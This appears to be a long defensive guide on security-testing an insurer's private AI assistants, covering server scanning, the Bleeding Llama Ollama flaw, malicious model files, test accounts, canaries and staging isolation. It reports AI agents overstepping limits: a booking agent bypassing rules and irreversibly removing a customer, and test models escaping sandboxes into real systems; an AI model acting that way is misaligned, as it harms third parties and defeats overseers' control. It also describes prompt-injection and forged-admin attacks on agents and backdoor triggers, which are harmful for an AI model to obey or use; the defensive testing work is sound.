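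Attackers can also get closer to white-box access than the objection implies. The base model may be public, and an attacker can rehearse on an imitation of the rest of the system. GPT-Red did this before attacking an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It received a description of the agent and a simulation to practise on, then attacked the real agent and achieved all three of its goals: it cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, had the agent order an item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancelled another customer's order. The successful message contained false details that made it appear to come from an administrator.

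The insurer can settle most disputes by experiment. When testers find a weakness through the weights, they should try to turn it into a prompt or document and send that to the complete assistant with every filter on. If the attack works, the weakness is a vulnerability. If it doesn't, the finding belongs in a separate part of the report, because attackers could use it if someone stole the weights or the insurer published them.

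### False comfort from outputs alone

The opposite worry is that a clean black-box test means very little. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) studies models that misbehave only on certain inputs, which are rare in the test and common in use. Suppose the insurer's assistant reveals other customers' details whenever a question contains a policy number in an old format. Such numbers appear in one in 10,000 of the scanner's prompts but in one in ten of the questions staff ask. A scan of 2,000 prompts would have an 82% chance of missing the problem.

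The insurer would need about 30,000 prompts for a 95% chance of meeting the trigger at least once, by the same arithmetic as the 3/*n* bound. Choosing prompts based on earlier replies does not help in Srivastava's worst case, where nothing in the replies hints at the trigger until a prompt happens to contain it. The success of adaptive attacks shows that real weaknesses are often less well hidden, so the result limits what testers can promise but does not predict what they will find.

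With access to logs, testers can draw their prompts from questions that staff have asked. One in ten of these will contain an old policy number, so about 30 prompts will be enough instead of 30,000. Testers don't need to see the model's internals to do this. Logs would not help them find a planted backdoor, however, because the trigger will not appear there until the attacker uses it.

Even with white-box access, testers still need large samples. Srivastava considers a probe, a small program that detects triggers from the model's internal activity. If the probe correctly identified 90% of triggers and 95% of harmless inputs, about 55,000 samples would be enough to guarantee, with 95% confidence, an estimate within five percentage points of the real failure rate. Fewer may be enough in practice, but a less accurate probe would need more.

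### The same assistant from outside and from inside

Suppose the insurer hires two testers, one who starts from the internet with only what a stranger would have, and another who is given a connection to the subnet, the logs and a copy of the weights.

| Weakness in the assistant | The tester outside | The tester inside |
|---|---|---|
| A forgotten test address that strangers can reach | Finds it by searching as an attacker would | Misses it if the company's own list of systems omits it |
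| Obedience to instructions hidden in a customer's invoice | Finds it only if some effect is visible from outside | Finds it in the tool logs, even if nothing left the network |
| Personnel files that the search fetches but the answer omits | Misses it | Finds it in the search log |
| A model that resists attacks only because of its filters | Misses it, because the answers look the same | Finds it by switching the filters off one at a time |
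| A filter that somebody disabled on the live system | Can find it if an attack reaches the live assistant | Misses it when testing only a copy |
| A customer's letter memorised during fine-tuning | Finds it only if a prompt happens to draw it out | Finds it through token probabilities, if the tester knows which text to check |
| Suppressed knowledge that further training restores | Misses it, unless a prompt also restores it | Finds it by fine-tuning a copy |
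| A backdoor in the weights | Almost always misses it | Sometimes finds it, unless the attacker prepared for the inspection |

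## Scanning the software and files that run the model

A tester with access to the weights, logs and subnet can still overlook an outdated inference server. The programs around a model are ordinary software, and a conventional vulnerability scanner checks them for published flaws and bad settings. But *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) points out that many scanners' databases barely cover AI software because it is so new.

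Suppose someone in the insurer's claims department installed Ollama on a spare Linux machine last winter to summarise letters. A dozen colleagues now use it over the office network, but the IT department has no record of it. A scan based on the list of registered models would check the professionally maintained vLLM server at 10.20.0.15 but miss the Ollama machine, which is the most likely to be out of date.

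### Finding models that nobody registered

According to Praetorian's *LLM Attack Surface*, a developer can start a model on a company laptop in under five minutes, and a team can set up an internal chatbot in an afternoon, without asking the security department. Discovery therefore has to cover whole address ranges, including office networks where no model is supposed to run.

The scanner first tries the ports that AI software normally uses, such as 11434 for Ollama, 8000 for vLLM and 8080 for llama.cpp. The port number is not enough to identify the software, because many ordinary web programs also use 8000 and 8080, and an owner can choose another port. The scanner therefore sends a request that each product answers differently and compares the reply with a stored signature.

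Praetorian's product, Guard, recognises 32 platforms like this and gives each match a confidence score from 1 to 100. It also requests a list of the server's models. A general test for OpenAI's request format, which many products copy, detects servers that have no signature of their own. Guard scans from the internet, so it can't reach the claims department's machine, but a scanner on the office network could use the same method.

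### From a version number to a finding

After identifying a product, the scanner reads its version and looks it up in a database of published flaws, most of which are numbered on the public CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) list. Tenable's *Ollama Multiples Vulnerabilities* (2025) describes a typical check, which reads Ollama's version from a reply header and reports two flaws if the version is old enough, with a warning that the scanner has not tested for either.

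Versions are hard to compare because projects label them differently. Llama.cpp numbers its builds in the style "b7824", and other projects use labels such as "2.3.dev" or "latest". Yang and colleagues warn that a program written for ordinary version numbers may stop with an error or incorrectly identify which version is older. Their scanner labels findings as "verified", "version-based" or "inferred", and an owner should confirm the last two kinds before taking a working system offline.

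A scanner can safely confirm a flaw by triggering a harmless symptom of it. In February 2026, radraccoon (2026) proposed such a check for vLLM in the public collection for the scanner Nuclei. The check requests the server's list of models, sends a deliberately broken image and searches the error message for a memory address. Versions 0.8.3 to 0.14.0 reveal the address, but version 0.14.1 does not. The contributor tried the check on both a vulnerable and a patched machine. Every such check needs both tests, because one that never raises an alarm gives the same result as a patched server. At the insurer, the scanner would also need vLLM's key. Without it, the server would reject both requests, and a careless report could record the refusal as a pass.

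After the repair, the tester repeats the check from the same place on the network, because an administrator may have updated the files on disk without restarting the server, leaving the old program running in memory.

### Scans with and without a login

All the checks so far run over the network without an account on the machine. A credentialed scan logs in and examines its installed programs, files and settings. Each approach misses flaws that the other finds.

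An unauthenticated network scan would miss a flaw in Ollama's Windows updater on a programmer's laptop. Tenable's *Ollama Path Traversal RCE in Update Mechanism (CVE-2026-42249)* explains that the updater uses unchecked text from the update server's reply to decide where to save a file. An attacker who can influence the reply can place a program in the folder that Windows runs at startup. If Ollama listens only at 127.0.0.1, as it should, it won't respond to a network scanner. Tenable's check has to run on the laptop itself, and it only reads the version number.

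A credentialed scan could miss the claims department's server if Ollama runs there in a container, a package that holds a program together with the files it needs. The change log in Tenable's *Ollama Installed (Linux)* (2025) shows that since April 2025 the search for Ollama has skipped the directories where containers keep their files. A network scan would still get a reply on port 11434. The insurer also needs to scan from the office network because logging in to a server can't show which other machines the firewall allows to reach it.

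### Bleeding Llama

*Bleeding Llama*, published by the security company Cyera in May 2026, describes a memory leak in Ollama, now CVE-2026-7482. The flaw was in the code that turns an uploaded file of weights into a new model. Files in Ollama's usual format, GGUF, record how many numbers each block holds, but Ollama did not check this count against the actual data. If a file declared far more numbers than it contained, Ollama continued reading into the neighbouring memory and saved what it found there as part of the new model. The attacker could then have Ollama upload that model to a server of their choice. The attack required three requests and no password.

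The leaked memory can include employees' prompts and conversations, system prompts, and environment variables that hold passwords and keys. If programmers connect a coding assistant to Ollama, the files it reads can leak too. At the insurer, a contractor on the office network could collect customers' details from letters that claims handlers had pasted in. Cyera recommends limiting the server's outgoing connections, which would stop an upload to the internet, but the contractor could have the server upload to a laptop on the same network instead.

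Version 0.17.1 fixes the flaw. A scan of the claims department's machine would go like this:

1. The scanner gets a reply on port 11434 and recognises Ollama.
2. It asks for the version, and the server reports 0.16.2.
3. It compares this with the published record, which lists every version before 0.17.1 as vulnerable.
4. It asks for the list of models without a password. If the server supplies the list, anyone on the office network can probably send the other requests too. The scanner stops there, because a full demonstration would copy colleagues' conversations into a file.
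5. An administrator installs a fixed version, restarts the server and puts a login in front of it. The tester then repeats the scan.

OSV's *CVE-2026-7482* (2026) also lists three test releases, 0.17.1-rc0 to 0.17.1-rc2, as vulnerable. A scanner that ignores everything after the hyphen would wrongly pass them in step 3.

Suppliers handle detection in different ways. *Latest Ollama vulnerability* (Kienow) gives users of the inventory tool runZero a search that lists every copy of Ollama the tool has found, whatever the version. Qualys' *Ollama Heap Out-of-bounds Read Vulnerability* (2026) names two checks, one of them in its container product. Customers without that product should ask whether the other check covers containers.

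#### Ten weeks without a warning

For a while, scanners that relied on published flaws could not have detected the Ollama flaw. GCVE's *Bleeding Llama* (2026), a vulnerability database's copy of Cyera's technical report, gives the timeline. Cyera told Ollama's developers about the flaw on 2 February. According to Mondoo, they released version 0.17.1 on 24 February with notes that described new features but did not mention security. In March, Cyera asked MITRE, which runs the CVE list, for a CVE number. It had not received one by late April and went to another issuer. The US government's record, NVD's *CVE-2026-7482* (2026), dates from 4 May.

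Owners who installed every update promptly were safe during those ten weeks. Waiting for a scanner's warning left the flaw in place, and anyone who compared the two versions of the source code could have found it.

#### Why prompts cannot reveal it

A prompt-based scanner such as garak sends text to the endpoint that generates answers. It would never upload a file, however many prompts it sent. Bleeding Llama is in the part of Ollama that handles uploaded files, and the attack doesn't involve the model that staff use. The stolen memory also doesn't appear in any answer, so a detector has nothing to examine. The update doesn't change the weights, so the claims department's model would have the same attack success rate before and after it.

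### What outsiders can count

Cyera estimates that about 300,000 Ollama servers are open to the internet and says that Ollama listens on every network interface by default. OSV's record contradicts the claim about the default, which it lists as 127.0.0.1, and attributes the exposure to a common change of settings.

The most detailed count is an older one by Hou, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*. They searched FOFA, a search engine for internet-connected machines, for the ports, page titles and headers of 15 tools, and had found 320,102 services by 20 April 2025. For most of the tools, they then sent harmless requests without a password to a random sample of the services.

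| Tool | Services found | Sampled | Responded to requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ollama | 155,423 | 384 | 309 (80%) |
| Open WebUI | 37,242 | 381 | 2 (0.5%) |
| Jupyter Notebook | 24,531 | 379 | 53 (14%) |
| vLLM | 6,077 | 362 | 10 (3%) |
| llama.cpp | 4,234 | 353 | 36 (10%) |

The total overstates the number of exposed language models. Jupyter Notebook is a general programming tool, and ComfyUI, another of the 15, mainly generates images. The total also exceeds the number of separate machines, since more than 6,000 of the services shared one domain name and two IP addresses. The high response rate for Ollama is the most useful result because it is consistent with Ollama having no built-in login.

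The security company Zenity studied the people and programs that look for such servers. From 22 February to 3 June 2026 it ran honeypots, which are decoy servers that record whoever contacts them, posing as Ollama and three other AI products. They received about 60,000 requests from 235 addresses that only checked whether a server was alive, and about 31,000 requests for lists of models. Two sources together sent about 44,000 greetings such as "hi", which probably make up most of the 60,000, so the volume is a poor measure of how many people were searching. One of the two also tried 40 different keys, including the placeholder "sk-1234". The insurer's scan should also try placeholder keys, because a fully updated server can pass every version check and still have a guessable key.

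Zenity interprets the traffic as a malicious campaign, partly because other services had already flagged nine of the ten busiest addresses. But it concedes that security researchers send similar requests, and it could not verify anyone's intent.

We can learn little about private servers from either study. Hou and colleagues could count only machines that respond to requests from the internet, so nobody can calculate from their figures what share of all model servers is exposed. Their response rates may not apply inside companies, where servers without a login are perhaps more common because owners trust the firewall. Zenity's decoys recorded strangers on the internet and would not have recorded a contractor in the insurer's office. The insurer would learn more by looking up its own public addresses in a search engine like FOFA and by placing a decoy on its own network, where no one has a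 reason to contact it.

### Model files that run code

The claims department also downloaded its model, and opening a model file in some formats can run a stranger's code. The best-known of these formats is pickle, Python's built-in way of saving data, which the AI library PyTorch uses for weights. *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) explains that a pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the saved data, and that these instructions can import and call any Python function. Normally they call functions that assemble tables of numbers, but a malicious file can call one that runs system commands before the model has received any prompts, with all the permissions of the person who opened the file.

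File scanners can be static or dynamic. A static scanner lists the functions that a file would import, without loading the file, and checks them against a list of forbidden or permitted functions. A dynamic scanner loads the file, preferably in a sandbox, and records the system calls that result, which takes more computing power. Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, runs three scanners made for model files and two for general malware.

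Malicious files exist but are rare. Pradhan and colleagues cite one project that found 91 malicious models among about 760,000 on Hugging Face, and another that found 14 among 12,793. Both figures exclude any malicious models the scanners missed.

Lists of forbidden functions are always incomplete, because Python has thousands of libraries and many of them can write files or start programs. *PickleBall* (2025) demonstrates this with a test file that passed both a static and a dynamic scanner. The static scanner's list lacked the function the file used to write to disk, and the dynamic scanner did not count writing a file as malicious. Pradhan and colleagues built files that at least sometimes evaded ten current scanners and PyTorch's own restricted loading mode.

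The insurer can avoid most of this risk by accepting only formats that hold numbers and descriptions, such as safetensors or GGUF. But the program that reads the file still needs updates. Bleeding Llama used a GGUF file, and OSV's *CVE-2025-53630* (2025) records an earlier flaw in llama.cpp that could let a malformed GGUF file make the program read or overwrite memory it should not touch. If the insurer must use a pickle file, someone should convert it on an isolated machine that holds no passwords.

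A file scanner looks for code, so it would miss a backdoor in the weights or an instruction hidden in a chat template, like the one in the NemoClaw demonstration. A clean result therefore gives no information about how the model behaves.

### Agent tools and chat windows

Many assistants now find their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets an AI application call functions on separate servers. Each MCP server supplies a name, a description and an input format for every tool. The server can have ordinary flaws, such as passing a user's text to the operating system as a command. A newer danger is that a malicious description can contain instructions, which the model reads as trusted text. A server's operator can change a description after the insurer has approved it, so the insurer should keep a copy of the approved version and compare it with the current one at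 each scan.

Chat interfaces are web applications and need the same tests as any other. Hou and colleagues mention a flaw in Open WebUI that let users upload arbitrary files, and the outsiders who got into McKinsey's Lilli used a database flaw.

### AI-Infra-Guard

Tencent's Zhuque Lab, where Yang and colleagues work, publishes an open-source scanner that covers most of these layers. According to Tencent's *AI-Infra-Guard*, the user enters a single address or a range, and the program identifies the AI software it finds there and checks the versions against known flaws. AppSec Santa's *AI-Infra-Guard* reports that release 4.5.0 covered 130 components with 1,888 rules. These figures don't show how many flaws the scanner finds in practice.

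The scanner uses a different method for each layer. It checks inference servers with fixed rules, because known versions have known flaws and repeated scans should give the same result. No fixed rule can decide whether a tool's description is deceptive, so for MCP servers an AI model reads the source code or queries the running server. The scanner tests agents by conversing with them, and tests the model by sending it jailbreak prompts and having an AI judge grade the answers. Users choose the AI model that the scanner uses, and choosing one hosted inside their network keeps the source code and test answers there. Because the scanner's model may read material written by an attacker, Yang and colleagues added defences against indirect prompt injection of the scanner.

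Tencent warns that AI-Infra-Guard has no authentication and should not run on a public network, and AppSec Santa repeats the warning. Even on a private network, anyone in the insurer's building who can open port 8088 on the tester's machine may be able to read a list of every unpatched model server. The program also stores keys for the models it tests. GCVE's *Tencent AI-Infra-Guard 4.0* lists an information leak in the task details page, and the notes for *AI-Infra-Guard v4.1.1* (2026) describe a change that hides keys there.

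The insurer should therefore require a login to the program, let only the testers' machines connect to it, and shut it down after each scan. Having it listen only on 127.0.0.1 would keep colleagues out, but DNS rebinding can still reach an unprotected local web server.

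## The accounts and privileges a test needs

Besides a network route to an assistant, a scanner needs an account on it, and the choice of account determines which failures the scan can find. The most powerful account is the wrong one for testing permissions, because the assistant will refuse the fewest requests from that account.

### One account for each role

Suppose the insurer also runs an HR assistant, which searches general documents such as the holiday policy, pay lists for each team, and personal files. It serves three roles:

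| Role | General documents | Team pay | Personal files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Manager | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
| HR | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |

Six of the nine combinations are permitted and three are forbidden. A scanner with only the HR account can test only the bottom row, where every combination is permitted, so it would find nothing wrong even if the search ignored permissions and returned personal files to everybody. The employee account covers two of the forbidden combinations and the manager account covers the third.

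Conventional security testing has a similar rule. *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008), from the US standards agency NIST, states that testers inside a network normally start with a general user's rights and knowledge and try to gain more. The guide allows administrator rights if the test's goal requires them. A credentialed scan of the insurer's servers may need administrator rights.

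#### Canaries in each class

To make leaks easy to recognise, the tester plants a canary in each class of document. The general one might say that the spare projector is called Marigold. The pay list might give a fictitious employee, Ilse Varga, a salary of €48,317, and her personal file might name a lighthouse keeper as her emergency contact. (Somebody should warn the payroll staff, or they may go looking for her bank details.)

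The tester then asks about all three facts from each of the three accounts. The employee should learn only the projector's name, the manager should also learn the salary, and HR should learn everything. HR's answers are the control. If HR can't find the lighthouse keeper either, the file probably wasn't indexed, and the manager's failure to find it isn't evidence that the access restrictions work.

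Two security consultancies describe similar methods. Redfox Security plants a document under one account, then searches for it from another using words close in meaning to the text. AppSec Labs also varies the phrasing, and tries to find out whether the system checks permissions before the search, between the search and the model, or not at all. It also looks for documents that lost their permissions when the software split them into passages. The search log helps with both of these checks.

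Each question needs repeating because answers vary (NVISO, *An introduction to automated LLM red teaming*, 2026). Testing ten phrasings five times each for nine combinations takes 450 prompts, of which 150 try something forbidden. If none of the 150 succeeds, the upper bound on the leak rate is 2% by the 3/*n* rule, or about 10% if all repeats of a phrasing count as one attempt.

#### What three accounts still miss

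The table doesn't distinguish between managers, but each manager should presumably see only their own team's pay. To test that, the insurer needs a second manager account with a different team, and a canary in each team's list. With two employee accounts, the insurer could also test whether one employee can read another's past conversations.

Users may also lie about who they are. Promptfoo's *Role-Based Access Control (RBAC) Plugin* generates prompts that request data or functions beyond the user's role. In one example, a new user claims there has been a mistake and the account should have administrator rights. Sending such a prompt from the employee account tests whether the assistant takes the user's role from the login or from what the user types. The plugin grades the assistant's response, so the tester should also check the search and tool logs.

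None of this works if the scanner bypasses the login, because a scanner connected straight to the vLLM server has no role. Rapid7's scanner can go through the chat page instead. According to Rapid7's *Scan LLMs for Vulnerabilities*, the customer records a chatbot session, typing "R7-PROMPT" where the attack prompts should go, and the scanner replays the recording. The insurer would run the scan once for each role. If a recording includes a login, the file needs the same protection as a password.

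#### Whose accounts they are

Scarfone and colleagues recommend giving each tester a separate account, never sharing administrator accounts, and disabling or deleting the accounts after the test. The insurer should also give the scanner its own accounts, so that anyone reading the logs can tell its prompts from those a person typed. All these accounts should belong to fictitious staff. If a tester borrowed a real manager's login, they would see real salaries, and the attacks would appear in the logs under the manager's name.

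The assistant also has its own account, which it uses to open documents and call tools. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which Australia's cyber agency, ASD, issued jointly with five others, recommends giving every AI agent a distinct identity and only the permissions its approved tasks require. If the HR assistant's account can open every file, one mistake in the application's permission check exposes them all. A tester should therefore list what that account can do before attacking the assistant.

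NIST is also preparing AI-specific versions of its security controls, including sets for assistants and agents. The project was renamed *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (COSIS) in October 2026, after an executive order changed the government's term for AI. It has so far produced only a concept paper and an outline for predictive AI, so the 2008 guide is still useful for planning a test, although it predates language models.

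### Five temporary privileges

Testers can imitate the assistant's users with one account for each role. To finish sooner or see why an attack worked, they need more privileges, each of which weakens a protection or exposes data.

| Privilege | What it is for | Narrowest form | Expiry | Audit record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raised rate limit | Finishing the scan in the agreed time | Test accounts only, from the scanner's address, at the planned speed | End of each scan | Old and new limits, who changed them, number of requests |
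| Route past the outer filter | Measuring the model without the filter | A separate address on a test copy, open only to the scanner | End of that run | Every request sent by this route |
| Log access | Seeing what the search fetched and which tools the assistant called | Read-only, for the test accounts' conversations | Acceptance of the final report | Who read which entries |
| Right to plant documents | Adding canaries and hidden instructions | One folder that feeds the normal indexing process | End of the test | Checksum of each document, with times of addition and removal |
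| Simulated tools | Letting an agent act without real effects | Replacements for tools that send or change something, for test accounts only | End of the test | Every attempted call and its contents |

OWASP AI Exchange's *Input threats* lists rate limits, monitoring and access control among the defences against hostile prompts, so the owner should record a raised limit as an exception to a security control. ASD's guidance forbids agents from delegating their powers without an expiry timer and a record of who granted what, which is a sensible rule for testers too. The access system should enforce the expiry, because people forget calendar reminders. After the deadline, the tester can send a burst of requests above the normal limit and a prompt that the filter always blocks, to confirm that both fail and the normal controls are back.

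#### Planting documents

The OWASP AI Exchange advises testers to add documents through the real indexing process, using the access an attacker would realistically have, such as a shared folder or a comment on a repair ticket. They should first confirm that the search finds the document, then test whether the model follows the instructions in it. Otherwise, an indexing fault could be mistaken for the model resisting the attack. Some of the documents should be poor matches for the question, since an attacker can't count on their document ranking first in the results.

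Testers can put harmless canaries in the live index. Hidden instructions are riskier there because the assistant may retrieve one while answering a real employee's question, and may act on it with that employee's rights. They belong in a test copy of the index or in a folder that only the test accounts can search.

Testers can also use the cleanup to check that deletion works. The OWASP AI Exchange has testers check that a deleted document disappears from the index and any cache. If the assistant can still give Varga's salary a day after the tester deleted the pay list, it may also reveal the contents of documents that HR deleted for legal reasons.

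#### Keeping the tester visible

Scarfone and colleagues say that administrators can set monitoring systems to ignore the testers' machines if that suits the goals of the test. This prevents false alarms, but the systems would also ignore an intruder who took over the scanner's machine and gained access to its several accounts and raised rate limit. It is safer to label the alerts as test traffic and keep recording them.

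The guide also recommends recording the time, tool and commands used for every test, along with the address of the testing machine. Administrators can compare that record with the assistant's log. Any request from the testing machine that appears in the log but not in the testers' record needs an explanation.

### When the agent acts

A successful attack on an agent may make it send mail or change a record, whereas a chatbot only produces text. Suppose the HR assistant can email staff and change holiday bookings. If 1% of 5,000 attack prompts lead it to send an email, the scan will send 50 emails, some of which may contain personal data.

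An agent can also cause damage when given an ordinary request. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an AI assistant that booked gym classes for a user. It changed the booking system without approval to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed, and it removed another customer from a waiting list, which it could not undo. Leaving harmful prompts out of a test is therefore not enough to protect live records.

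A simulated mail tool records the recipient and text and returns a confirmation that the message was sent, but sends nothing. It needs the same name, description and input format as the real tool, and similar replies, because the model reads all of these and may behave differently if they change. A simulated tool doesn't show whether the real one would have refused the request, so the tester has to check that separately with forged requests aimed at a fictitious employee's records.

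A backup taken just before the scan may be enough for changes that the insurer can reverse, such as holiday bookings on a test copy. ASD's guidance recommends rollback for agents in general. Restoring a backup can't recall an email, though, so tools that send messages or money should be simulated throughout a broad scan.

If the assistant saves notes from one conversation for use in the next, an early attack can influence later answers, and the tester will no longer know which prompt caused a failure. The insurer should clear the test accounts' memory between attacks, except when an attack is meant to persist. It should also exclude the test conversations from any data it uses for fine-tuning.

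### How much load a scan creates

A scan of 5,000 prompts at 6 seconds each takes 30,000 seconds, or 8 hours and 20 minutes, if the scanner sends one at a time. With ten running at once, it takes

$$\frac{5{,}000 \times 6}{10} = 3{,}000 \text{ seconds} = 50 \text{ minutes}$$

The scanner then sends about 100 prompts a minute. If the assistant normally allows each user 20 a minute, the same scan takes 4 hours and 10 minutes, so testers ask for a higher limit. Repeating every prompt five times at 100 prompts a minute takes just as long.

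The scan may take longer than fifty minutes, because that estimate assumes the server answers ten simultaneous prompts as quickly as one. At the pace of the scan in the Prisma AIRS CLI walkthrough, 5,000 prompts would take nearly three hours. Long answers slow a scan, and so does running the judge on the same graphics processor as the assistant. Employees who use the assistant during the scan would also wait longer for answers.

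The insurer can find out how many prompts to send at once by sending a few dozen one at a time, then five at a time, then ten, and recording how long the answers take. If answers take 12 seconds with ten prompts at a time, the scanner gains little over sending five. The scanner should stop automatically when response times or errors pass an agreed level, since nobody may be watching at night.

A test doesn't have to send every prompt from every account. Sending all 5,000 prompts from three accounts would take two and a half hours, even at the optimistic speed of 100 a minute. Probes for invented software packages, for example, don't depend on the user's role, so one account is enough. The 450 permission prompts need all three accounts, but they take less than five minutes at that speed.

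### A staging copy or the live system

A staging copy is a second installation used for tests. Scarfone and colleagues advise using one for techniques likely to make a system unavailable, and suggest filling it with false personal data if the test could expose real data to people who aren't allowed to see it. They also warn that copies usually differ from the live system in some way, so testers miss vulnerabilities.

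The insurer can check that the staging copy has the same model, settings and filters as the live system, but document permissions are harder to copy. The staging index contains invented files with permissions set last week, so scanning it cannot reveal permission mistakes in the live index. For example, a manager may have opened a live folder to the whole company in 2019 to share one spreadsheet and never restricted it again.

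The insurer therefore needs to test both the staging copy and the live system. It can run the thousands of hostile prompts, the hidden instructions and the tests without filters on the staging copy. It can run the 450 permission prompts on the live system in the evening, after switching off the test accounts' tools for sending or changing things. Canaries alone would not find the folder from 2019, because they test only the places where somebody planted them. The tester should therefore also use the employee account to ask for salaries and medical notes in general, and have someone from HR review whatever the search fetches.

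#### Sealing the copy

A staging copy protects other systems only if it is separate from them. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic reported that its models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations during security tests. The models were attempting capture-the-flag exercises, in which a player breaks into a practice target. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic found the incidents when it reviewed more than 141,000 test runs.

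According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, the prompts told the models that the environment was simulated and had no internet access, but did not limit where the models could look. In four runs, the fictional target had the same name as an active internet domain. The tests ran without the classifiers and monitoring that Anthropic uses on its generally available models, and Anthropic says these would have blocked the behaviour.

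An organisation that removes a filter for a test relies more on network isolation, and should check it first. From the staging machine, the tester can try to open an outside website and a live internal server, and start the scan only if both attempts fail. Fictitious companies in the test should use domain names ending in ".example" or ".test", which internet naming rules reserve so that nobody can register them.

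Correct settings may not contain a very capable agent. Anthropic began its review after OpenAI disclosed that OpenAI's models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability and reached Hugging Face's production systems. The HR assistant is unlikely to do this by itself, but an AI attacker that the insurer uses to test it might. The insurer should run such an attacker on a machine that holds no real passwords, and have a person ready to disconnect it.

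### The scanner as a target

By the end of a test, the scanner's machine may hold the passwords of the test accounts, the model's key, the supplier's key, a list of successful attacks and the transcripts that prove them. In their guide, Scarfone and colleagues describe such information as "a blueprint and roadmap" for an attacker. The guide predates AI scanners, whose transcripts may also contain secrets leaked during the test.

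OSV's *CVE-2026-33634* (2026) records that on 19 March 2026 an attacker used stolen credentials to publish a malicious version of Trivy, a widely used open-source vulnerability scanner. The attacker also redirected to malware 76 of the 77 version tags of a component that runs Trivy automatically when developers build software. A tag is a label that a project can move from one piece of code to another, so a company that had used the same tag for a year could receive the malware.

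According to GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Aquasecurity/Trivy package*, the malicious version of Trivy collected login keys, cloud credentials and environment variables, encrypted them and sent them out in a web request. AI scanners keep secrets in the same places. Trend Micro, for example, tells customers to store its key in an environment variable. That keeps the key out of shared configuration files, but it doesn't protect the key from a malicious program on the same machine.

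Scarfone and colleagues recommend evaluating every tool before a test, by anything from downloading it from a trusted site to reviewing its code in depth. The malicious Trivy came from the project's own release page, so the lighter check would have passed it. Three further precautions would have helped:

- Identify the scanner's code by its checksum instead of a tag or version name, so that nobody can substitute other code unnoticed.
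- Wait a few days before installing a new release, unless it fixes a flaw in the scanner itself. The scan will lack the newest checks for those days.
- Let the scanner's machine connect only to the model and any supplier that the test needs. Malware on it then has far fewer places to send what it steals.

Narrow accounts also limit the damage if credentials are stolen. A thief with the employee and manager test accounts could read general documents, a fictitious team's pay list, and anything the assistant leaks. The HR account can open real personal files, so the insurer should enable it only for the minutes needed to confirm the canaries.

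When its test ends, the insurer should disable every test account and key at the same time, then try each one to confirm that it no longer works. Mondoo's *CVE-2026-33634* explains that Trivy's developers replaced their credentials after an earlier attack but did not revoke all the old ones at the same time. The attacker could have used an old credential that still worked to steal the new ones and keep access for the 19 March attack.

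#### Storing the results

Scarfone and colleagues recommend encrypting the results, storing them apart from the everyday network, restricting who can read them, and destroying them once nobody needs them. A supplier may hold another copy. Trend Micro's console displays the full transcript of every attack, so anyone with the right role can read what the assistant disclosed. Rapid7 analyses the attack data with AI models in its own cloud. The company says the data stays in that cloud and that it doesn't train its models on the data. The insurer's deletion date should apply to suppliers' copies too.

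Canaries, the fake records planted for a test, make the results safer to keep. A transcript that reveals the salary of Ilse Varga, an invented employee, proves that the permission check failed without exposing anyone's real pay. Broader probes may still expose real data. For those, the insurer can keep the prompt, the verdict and the steps to repeat the attack, and delete the model's answer once someone has fixed the flaw and repeated the test.

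## Who inside an organisation should be allowed to run tests

Anyone who can reach a private model can usually attack it. A programmer at the insurer needs only a laptop on the office network, a free copy of garak and the model's key to send thousands of hostile prompts to 10.20.0.15. The programmer is authorised only if the model's owner has agreed to let them run that test at that time and keep the results. Without that agreement, the monitoring team can't tell the programmer from an intruder, claims handlers may wait longer for their answers, and Mrs Novak's letter may end up on the programmer's laptop.

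### What products allow by default

Commercial testing products have their own permissions, but the default settings can let many people run tests. Microsoft's AI Red Teaming Agent attacks models and agents on Foundry, the company's cloud platform for building AI applications. According to Microsoft's *Run AI Red Teaming Agent in the cloud*, using it requires only the Foundry User role on the project. Microsoft describes this role as the platform's least privileged and suggests it for ordinary developers. People who can assign roles get it automatically. Users can also start runs through a wizard, without writing code (Microsoft, 2025). In practice, everyone who builds in a project can attack its models and agents.

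Letting everyone with the project role run tests makes sense for an unfinished agent, because its developers could type the same prompts by hand and would probably test less if they had to ask permission first. It is too permissive for a finished assistant with access to real documents and tools, since having the role doesn't mean that HR has agreed to let someone read whatever the assistant reveals. The organisation can define a narrower custom role, or put the live assistant in a separate project where few people have the role. Neither measure works if staff log in with a shared key, because a key gives full access regardless of role.

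Check Point's product has a similar default. Lakera's *Roles & Access* explains that customers sort their targets and scans into folders, and that everyone in the organisation is automatically a Member of one shared folder. A single permission covers both creating content and running scans, and Members appear to have it. If the insurer registered its HR assistant in the shared folder, a colleague in marketing could probably scan it and read the results. Registering the assistant in a folder with few members avoids this.

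### Should builders test their own model?

The people with the easiest access to an assistant are usually the ones who built it. The argument for giving the job to somebody else goes like this:

1. Builders gain from a pass, because a failed test delays the release and gives them more work.
2. People who gain from a pass tend to choose tests that produce one, even if they don't mean to.
3. Builders also share the assumptions that caused a flaw, so they don't think of testing them.
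4. Builders will therefore miss flaws that other testers would find.

Self-interest can easily affect the results of model testing. Gao's comparison of judges showed that changing the judge alone can turn a high attack success rate into a low one. A team close to release can, without cheating, stop looking for a better judge once the figures look good. But builders also have to repair whatever goes wrong later, and repairs are cheaper before release. Their interest in finding flaws is strongest early in a project and weakest in the last week. This is a good reason to let someone else decide whether the assistant is ready, but not to stop builders scanning it during development.

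Shared assumptions are harder to correct. If the HR assistant's developer believes that the document search checks folder permissions, they won't plant a canary in a forbidden folder, because there seems to be nothing to test. A ready-made scanner helps a little because other people wrote its probes, but the developer still chooses which account it uses.

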